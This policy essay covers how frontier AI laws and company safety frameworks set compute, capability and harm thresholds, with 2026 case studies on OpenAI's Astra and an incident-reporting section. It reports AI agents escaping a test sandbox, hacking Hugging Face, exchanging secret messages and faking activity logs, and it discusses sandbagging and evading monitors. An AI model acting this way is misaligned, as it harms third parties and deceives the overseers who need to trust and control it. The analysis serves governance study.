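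If training efficiency triples every year, lowering a compute threshold tenfold offsets only about two years of gains. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates for 2026, it would also roughly triple the number of models covered. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues instead recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly.

The disagreement is mostly about what a compute threshold is for. Erben and colleagues want it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because they expect new dangers to appear there first. Those models use more compute every year, so the threshold has to rise. Someone worried about a particular skill, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, needs a separate threshold that falls, because models can reach that skill with less compute every year and it doesn't become less dangerous when better models come along.

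A threshold that moves with the frontier suits the first purpose. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. That would solve the problem of ever-growing coverage, but it wouldn't have caught the Claude models that McCandlish described. If the largest runs now take about 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, where it is already. The rule would also depend on the size of the largest run, which companies keep secret, and a rival's larger run could change a developer's legal position partway through training.

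Another approach is to regulate the company instead of the model. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* credits the $500 million revenue test, together with the compute line, with keeping the law's scope clear. But under the state laws, the revenue test only narrows the compute line's coverage and never extends it. To close the gap, a company-level trigger would have to apply on its own, without the compute line. A company that spends billions of dollars on AI research would then have the same duties for every model it trains, and no improvement in algorithms would exempt its best model. Ball made a similar point about the original executive order, which he saw as a way to get four large companies to talk to the government, and a legislature can identify four large companies without measuring training compute.

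Research spending would be a better threshold than revenue, which misses laboratories with no sales. Both measures miss a small firm that has distilled someone else's model, as does training compute.

Company-level figures can also show how much effort goes into making AI better, which figures for a single training run can't. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide all their compute and that an independent auditor check the disclosures. In their illustration, a company uses 64 percent for research on capabilities, 19 percent to serve customers and 4 percent for other research, including safety. They aim to slow the whole field by moving compute out of capabilities research. The disclosures would be useful even to a government that didn't want to slow the field, because much of the work on better algorithms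 happens in experiments that aren't counted in a released model's training compute.

California may go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California in November, recommends baseline safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. If the standards apply to all companies, it matters much less which models count as frontier models. But thousands of harmless developers would also have to comply, and whether that is tolerable depends on how demanding the standards are.

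AI companies have been discussing a measure between compute and capability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text before any reinforcement learning. They could agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who called loss "directionally much better than just compute" because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute.

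Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code, so a developer could hold its loss constant and still make a model far more capable. A legal limit would also require every developer to measure loss on the same text, since some text is much easier to predict.

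The last option is to define a frontier model by what it can do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write such a definition, based on the abilities that matter for catastrophic risk, and update it as the technology changes. The European definition of "high-impact capabilities" already works partly this way, since compute only creates a presumption that a model has them. Unlike any compute threshold, a capability-based definition would treat an efficient model and an inefficient one alike if they could do the same things.

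California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the state's legal definition of a frontier model, though only the legislature can make the change. The statute directs the department to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. These criteria are nearly the same as those Bommasani and colleagues list, and they favour a definition based on compute over one based on capability.

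## Can dangerous capabilities be measured before they cause harm?

A legal definition based on capability would need a test to show whether a model meets it. Some of the companies that build the most advanced models have run such tests under their own policies since 2023. Each developer tests new models for abilities that would make them dangerous without extra protection, and promises certain safeguards if it finds any. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counts twelve companies with a published policy.

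### From a threat to a test score

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, staff identify the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm, then set a threshold at the minimum abilities it would need to do so. The company calls this threshold a Critical Capability Level.

In a hypothetical example of setting a capability threshold, specialists consider a small group with some laboratory training that wants to grow a known pathogen. They conclude that most such groups would get stuck when an experiment fails and nobody can work out why, so they decide to test models on troubleshooting. They write 200 problems, find that working virologists solve 40 percent of them, and decide that a model scoring 50 percent could supply the help the group lacks. They set the warning threshold lower, at 35 percent, because months may pass before the next tests and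 the model could improve in the meantime.

DeepMind calls tests of this kind "early warning evaluations" and the alarm an "alert threshold". When a model reaches the threshold, experts examine it more closely and the company draws up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but if the experts decide the model is still far from the dangerous level, the company may move the threshold instead.

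DeepMind applies two kinds of safeguard once a model reaches the Critical Capability Level. Security measures make the model's weights harder to steal, which matters because a thief could remove any protections. Deployment measures, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts and verifying users, make the model harder to misuse through DeepMind's own service. Before the model is released, staff must also write a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable), and an internal body must approve it. For misuse risks, DeepMind requires this approval only before external release, so it can keep developing the model and using it internally without it.

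European law gives company policies of this kind some legal weight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer can show compliance with the AI Act by signing the EU's Code of Practice, and that signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The Code calls for measurable tiers of risk based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the signatory's models have not yet reached. It names four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Each company still chooses its own thresholds. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

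### Three thresholds

DeepMind has two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses the higher one, a Critical Capability Level, if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and this adds to expected harm "at severe scale". Uplift means helping people do more than they could without generative AI. The lower threshold concerns attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm.

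OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, with no human involved, it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems. A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the software's makers don't know about, and a hardened system has extra protection against attack. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

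The test for automated AI research in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve. That is a higher bar, because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. By July, the policy had reached version 3.4.

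Only OpenAI's Critical level depends solely on what a model can do. DeepMind's higher biological threshold refers to expected harm, which also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how well society would cope. Anthropic's threshold depends on the pace of a whole field. DeepMind has a similar one, which a model meets only when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially. This is an effects-based threshold, although the effect is faster research and not yet a harm. DeepMind reasonably uses its own experience as evidence here because few outsiders are likely to put more effort into AI research than Google does, whereas criminals may try harder than the company's testers to get a weapon design out of a model.

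### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI first treated a model as having High cybersecurity capability in February 2026. Its first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level followed in March, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). By August the company was dealing with the level above High.

On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company introduced stricter security for the model, including isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training.

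OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold eleven days later. The new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computation as the jobs it monitored. If it flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to stop the job.

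OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both Astra's test results and a break-in at Hugging Face by another of its unreleased models. It had stopped some training for two weeks after the break-in. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Because the company cited both events together, outsiders can't tell how much delay Astra's results would have caused on their own. The pause announced on 7 August is the clearest consequence of the capability threshold.

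OpenAI made its final decision on 1 September, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three main pieces of evidence. First, Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in its training data, OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Finally, experts tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer, and on the operating system it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

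This is strong evidence, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the expert tests that OpenAI described cover one browser and one operating system. Someone had to judge that success on those two would carry over to other critical systems.

OpenAI decided at the same time that its safeguards were good enough to release Astra. It planned to give a small group of testers the most advanced cyber abilities first and expand access for defenders afterwards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company warned the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated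 to cybersecurity.

The threshold worked as an ex ante rule should, because OpenAI changed how it handled the model before anyone had misused it and acted on a result it could not rule out instead of waiting for proof. But the same company wrote the threshold, chose the tests, interpreted them, and decided 25 days after its first announcement that the safeguards were sufficient. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was also working on a new version of the framework.

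### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with existing chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

Treating a model as over the lower line means applying safeguards to it. Anthropic's October 2024 plans for safeguards at roughly this level had four layers: checks on who gets access, classifiers that screen requests and answers as the model produces them, slower monitoring of completed conversations, and a rapid response when someone gets round the other three. The company's judgement that Mythos 5.2 is below the higher line exempts the model from any further protection that line would call for.

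Anthropic revised the higher threshold in May to "better track the threat model of concern". A revision can make a threshold more accurate, and the company publishes a marked-up copy of each new version so readers can check what changed. But the May revision makes earlier results harder to compare with later ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the November release, agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

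### What a low score can hide

A high score on a well-made test is fairly good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. Elicitation, the process of drawing out what a model can do, may have been incomplete.

Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 10 percent of its attempts, and its developer has set the alarm at 50 percent. If testers allow one attempt per task, the model scores 10 percent and looks safe. If they allow ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

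1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

With ten attempts, the same model scores 65 percent and crosses the threshold. Allowing ten attempts is the fairer test here because an attacker can keep trying and can see immediately when an exploit works.

Anthropic made this mistake in its first year under the policy. When it reviewed that year in October 2024, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason step by step. It thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. Under the EU's Code, signatories should match the effort that a realistic attacker would make. This is the right standard, but it is hard to verify because attackers may have years to work on a model that testers had for only weeks.

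Small samples add to the problem. If a model fails all 20 tasks on a test, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Someone who can make a few thousand attempts could expect to succeed at least once even if the rate were far lower.

Developers try to allow for all this with a safety margin. Anthropic's early policy called for a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, so that a model that passed its tests would still be safe after much more training. In the 2024 review, the company admitted that its methods could not predict this confidently and that it had relied on rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving smoothly.

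### Tests that run out

Tests can also become too easy. Once a model gets everything right, as Astra did on ExploitBench, the test can't distinguish it from a much more capable successor. OpenAI could write a harder test because people keep finding new browser flaws. In other fields, a good replacement takes longer to build and may become too easy within a few months.

Tests can become inadequate for ruling out a dangerous capability, as happened with automated AI research. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. On 10 February the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". So it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage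 the company's work, which the policy required only for models above the threshold. This was in effect a precaution in case the determination was wrong. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which relies more on regular risk reports covering all its models.

### Models that notice the test

The discussion so far has assumed that a model performs as well as it can, but a model that detects that it is being tested might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Capability thresholds are especially exposed to sandbagging because a low score lets a model avoid restrictions.

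Models can often recognise tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The best models did far better than chance, though not quite as well as people. A model that recognises a test may never cheat on it, but evaluators lose one of the main reasons for trusting the result, which is that the model can't tell the test from real use.

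Measurement is hardest when testers want to know what a model would choose to do, rather than what it can do. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result may well be a sign of better alignment, as OpenAI believes, but a model that recognised the bait would have produced the same result. Testers can't tell from the figures alone which explanation is correct.

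DeepMind has a threshold for models that understand their own situation well enough, and are good enough at getting round basic oversight, that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Once a model reaches it, DeepMind periodically assesses the risk from the model's use both inside and outside the company. The threshold is useful as a warning that other tests may be unreliable, but a model that was hiding its abilities could also hide the ones this threshold measures.

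### From the test to the laboratory

Even a perfect measurement of what a model knows may be a poor guide to what people can do with its help. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It compared two groups drawn from 153 people with little laboratory experience, one with access to the internet and the other with access to both the internet and leading language models. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from genetic material. The investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

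Only four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the group without it. When the tasks were pooled afterwards, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

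Language models already scored very well on written biology tests at the time of the trial, but handling cells and liquids takes practice that a chatbot can't supply. The trial is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof that a model can turn a novice into a virologist.

The trial is weaker evidence that the models were safe. Only nine people finished in total, so it would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. It also provides little evidence about people with some training, who may gain the most from advice and fit DeepMind's description of "low to medium resourced actors".

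The study's timing matters as much as its size. The participants finished in August 2025, the paper appeared the following February, and by November 2026 Anthropic was assessing Mythos 5.2, a model several generations newer. A developer could not delay every release by six months to run a trial in which novices learn to grow cells. The measurement closest to real harm is also the slowest, so its results will usually apply to models that better ones have already replaced.

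This problem is much smaller for cyber tests. An exploit that works on an up-to-date browser in a test will generally work on the same browser elsewhere, and the test takes only hours. It remains uncertain what would happen next, such as whether defenders would notice the intruder or a patch would arrive first. The close match between test and real-world results probably explains why OpenAI could point to specific break-ins when it declared Astra Critical, while judgements about biology still require more steps of inference.

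### Dangers nobody listed

All the tests described so far look for something specific. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues for limiting computation directly, mainly because testers can't search for a failure that nobody has imagined. If larger training runs tend to increase many abilities at once, a compute threshold also covers the abilities nobody has imagined.

Company practice gives the objection some support. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they reviewed scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The companies' policies concentrate on a few fixed categories, mainly weapons and cyber attacks. The EU's Code requires signatories to consider risks beyond its four named ones, but a company can write tiers only for risks it has identified.

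Training compute indicates how dangerous a model might be only if tests have linked compute to dangerous abilities. To choose a sensible compute threshold, a regulator could test a series of models built with similar methods and increasing amounts of compute. If the models are poor at troubleshooting failed experiments at 10^24 operations, mediocre at 10^25 and expert at 10^26, a threshold of 10^25 leaves some margin. The regulator would repeat the tests regularly, because better training methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability.

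Calibrating a compute threshold on known dangers answers the charge that it is arbitrary, but gives up part of the original argument. The threshold is then in the right place only for those dangers. One that nobody has imagined might appear at a tenth of the compute, and no test would have shown it. A compute threshold can still make regulators look at large new models even when nobody has a specific worry about them.

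A general measure of ability could do the same job while taking better methods into account. Pachocki has proposed a measure that isn't tied to any one danger, which *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports as perplexity. DeepMind already uses general measures in a more modest way. It compares the size, origin and general benchmark scores of new versions of a model with those of the last one it tested fully, and a large enough jump can lead to new dangerous-capability tests. It may apply the same check to models that are not at the frontier.

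Companies can also test models that fall below a legal compute threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws such as the AI Act, says that the older *Preparedness Framework* "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". Such a policy can cover small, efficient models, but only at companies that choose to have one.

Open-ended testing can reduce the problem a little. Astra found two previously unknown browser flaws in a test built around known ones, and someone reading the results closely could see an ability that the score was not designed to record. Such testing is unlikely to reveal dangers that take months to develop or that appear only when millions of people use a model.

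### Vague lines and interested judges

Independent reviewers have mostly criticized how companies write their thresholds. Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores are not simply the result of impossible criteria.

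Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, as in DeepMind's "expected harm at severe scale". Two honest experts could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has crossed that threshold. DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

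*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found related faults in the cyber thresholds. Many relied only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and were weakly linked to evidence about real attacks. Companies also set different thresholds. Amazon's concerned a moderately skilled attacker, for instance, while Meta's described outcomes such as large-scale fraud. xAI had no cyber threshold at the time and relied on its models to refuse harmful requests. A model could therefore exceed one company's threshold but not another's.

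Some vagueness in a threshold may be useful. A precise score gives developers a target to train towards, and it can become meaningless once the test leaks or models reach the top score. OpenAI's cyber threshold seems a reasonable compromise because it describes a concrete achievement without tying it to one benchmark. Experts can disagree about what counts as "many" or "hardened", but they can try to reproduce a reported browser break-in.

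Discretion over what happens next is harder to defend. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say. Anthropic's original policy was firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In the 2026 versions, Anthropic says it remains free to pause even where the policy doesn't require it.

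Some policies also make a company's response depend on its competitors. DeepMind reasons that releasing a model adds little risk if a rival has already released an equally capable one with weak protections. This is often true of a single release, but if all the companies reason this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. Stelling and colleagues warn about this collective weakening.

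The SaferAI scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. The review also came out before the 2026 rewrites, which brought some improvement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the new lower tiers and stronger security but finds the governance section thin, with limited accountability to anyone outside the company. In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

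In November, OpenAI went further in one respect by letting four outside organisations work on its premises. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and says their work covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The programme has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI had also promised in August to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra's abilities. Outsiders can now see and contribute much more of the evidence, but the company still decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and deciding that it has can delay a product worth billions of dollars.

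## What happens when an AI law waits for harm?

American AI laws cover developers based on training compute, but much of what those developers must report depends on harm. California, New York and Illinois all require reports of "critical safety incidents", and most of the incidents they list involve someone getting hurt. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's servers. A California official later said the event had not met the state's threshold for reporting.

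### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its harm threshold in its definition of "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Property damage includes damage to intangible property but not a fall in a company's share price. An earlier draft set the figure at more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

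The harm must also come about in one of three ways. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. A dam collapse that killed a thousand people because a model gave engineers bad advice would fall outside the definition. Like the test for cyber force, the definition depends partly on how the harm happens.

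SB 53 uses its definition of catastrophic risk in two ways. Large developers have to assess catastrophic risks before they release a model, so here the figure of 50 people describes a disaster they are trying to prevent. Harm has to occur first only when the law uses the same definition to decide what counts as a critical safety incident.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Harm needed before the developer must report |
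|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count |

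Under SB 53, a thief could copy the weights of the world's most capable model without causing a reportable incident, as long as nobody got hurt. The law's whistleblower section defines the theft category more broadly, to include theft that results in property damage or loss. The same theft might therefore count as a critical safety incident for an employee's legal protection but not for the company's duty to report.

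Some misuse could also go unreported. Suppose someone uses a chatbot's advice to make a nerve agent and kills 40 people. Nobody stole the model's weights, the developer never lost control of the model, and the model didn't deceive the developer. On the ordinary reading of the law, the developer wouldn't have to report the attack, because 40 deaths is below the threshold for a catastrophic risk.

When an incident qualifies, the developer must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to the state includes the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request. Every developer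 of a frontier model has this duty, but the clause that sets the penalty, up to $1 million per violation, names only large developers.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law. The laws differ mainly in their reporting deadlines, and CSIS gives the RAISE Act's deadline as 72 hours.

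The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold for harm. A "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, so the nerve agent attack would qualify. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories two to fifteen days to make a first report, depending on the kind of incident, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

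The European rules still mostly depend on harm that has already happened, and they require little follow-up once an incident is reported. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

### The Hugging Face breach

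OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and it had switched off the filters that normally stop them. It intended the agents to stay inside an isolated environment, but they got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which they had inferred might hold the answers to the test.

The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the prototype and had since deactivated and encrypted it.

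Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without naming OpenAI, which came forward five days later. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. The number of agents became public only in late August. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. OpenAI confirmed METR's figure for the attack.

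The known damage was small by the standards of SB 53. The agents took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. They also got into four accounts, each on a different online service, and used two of them to relay traffic and store data. Nobody was hurt, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited. In the week of OpenAI's disclosure, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

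If people had done the same thing, the law would have applied even without any deaths. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told KQED that a foreign government behind such a break-in would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking.

### Applying the statute

The three categories that require harm don't apply, because there are no deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. That leaves only the deception category, and Arnold and Llerena find each of its elements uncertain.

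To meet this condition, a frontier model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, but Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might just have tried every available way to solve the task. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR reported in August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes the case for deception much stronger. Faking a log is a fairly clear way to deceive whoever reads it, though lawyers can argue about whether software has intentions.

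The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED takes this to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the words more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking on a set task in a closed environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better. It also makes more sense of the law, because much of an unreleased model's use is in tests, and the broader reading would exempt much of what it might do wrong.

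Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. The breach was far from causing mass injury, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities could make its mistakes more dangerous. But the statute names autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control as two of the three routes to catastrophe, and the breach involved both. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said it implied that abilities seen in tests also apply to real systems.

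The breach probably wasn't clearly reportable based on what outsiders knew in July. By the end of August, one could reasonably argue that it was. The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so evidence of faked logs could arguably have triggered it even if the break-in hadn't.

The state reached its view before that evidence came out. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The committee's background paper for the hearing describes SB 53 as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The paper leaves out deception, the only category that might have applied.

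Even if SB 53 had applied, it wouldn't have required OpenAI to inform officials sooner. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 13 July, the last day in Hugging Face's count, its reporting deadline would have been 28 July, a week after it told the public. The 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act would have fallen on 16 July, but the act hadn't taken effect.

California has another reporting channel that doesn't depend on harm. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. These summaries could have warned the state about the general danger if OpenAI's assessments had identified it. But only staff with a specific need to know may see them. The office may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but the clause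 allowing this doesn't mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find restrictions of this kind confusing, since the federal government would usually have to deal with a threat to national security.

### Harm or compute

So far the explanation for the gap has been the harm requirement and a deception category that is difficult to apply. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic gave a different explanation in his December post about training compute, saying that California's own review had attributed the gap to the 10^26 threshold.

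SB 53 requires developers to report incidents involving their frontier models. If neither of OpenAI's models was trained with more than 10^26 operations, neither was a frontier model, and the argument about deception would be irrelevant. The law would only have encouraged OpenAI to report the incident, even if the agents had killed a hundred people.

Snow's phrase fits either explanation, because both the compute line and the harm requirement are thresholds. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met SB 53's "thresholds" when the bill passed. Mission Local took her to mean the level of threat that requires a report. But she spoke of companies rather than incidents, and companies can also meet a compute threshold, so she may have meant that.

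California published its review on 18 November, and the Governor's announcement lists recommendations that would deal with both problems. The state would expand incident reporting, which could remove the harm requirement, and set baseline standards for all AI developers, which would make the compute threshold matter less. These proposals are consistent with McCandlish's account but don't confirm it. He works for a company that has been asking Congress for a lower compute threshold, although that doesn't make him wrong.

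Outsiders don't know how much compute OpenAI used to train either model, so they can't tell which condition failed first. That may not matter much to a legislature. If California lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, lawyers would still argue about whether the agents' deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Rewriting the definition of an incident wouldn't help if the models were below 10^26. Unless California knows that both models were above that threshold, it has to change both parts of the law to be sure of covering a similar event.

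Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that it would have covered the breach. His argument on harm is reasonable, because SB 1047 would have required some reports even if no harm followed, for example when a model acted autonomously without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. But the bill also had a 10^26 threshold, so his claim depends on the same unpublished numbers.

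Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want reporting to extend well below the frontier. The breach worries them less than a June demonstration at the University of Toronto, where researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No compute threshold in the state laws would catch models that small. A reporting duty also wouldn't help much against a criminal who released such a worm, because he wouldn't file a report, though the victims and outside researchers might. SB 53 already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the same narrow definition applies.

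### Is a high bar worth having?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policies, because AI changes so fast that rules written too early may not work. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law's incident categories defeat this purpose, because if companies report only events that kill people or do massive damage, the government will mostly receive information it already has.

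Officials can still learn something important from a report made after a disaster, though it comes too late to prevent that disaster. After a nerve agent attack that killed 40 people, for example, the police would know about the deaths, but perhaps only the developer would know that its model had helped.

Their other argument is harder to answer. Under SB 53, a developer doesn't have to tell anyone until it has concluded that its model deceived it and that this shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Investigators usually find out whether these things are true after an incident. In OpenAI's case, the strongest public evidence of deception came from METR's report on 26 August, more than a month after OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed the breach.

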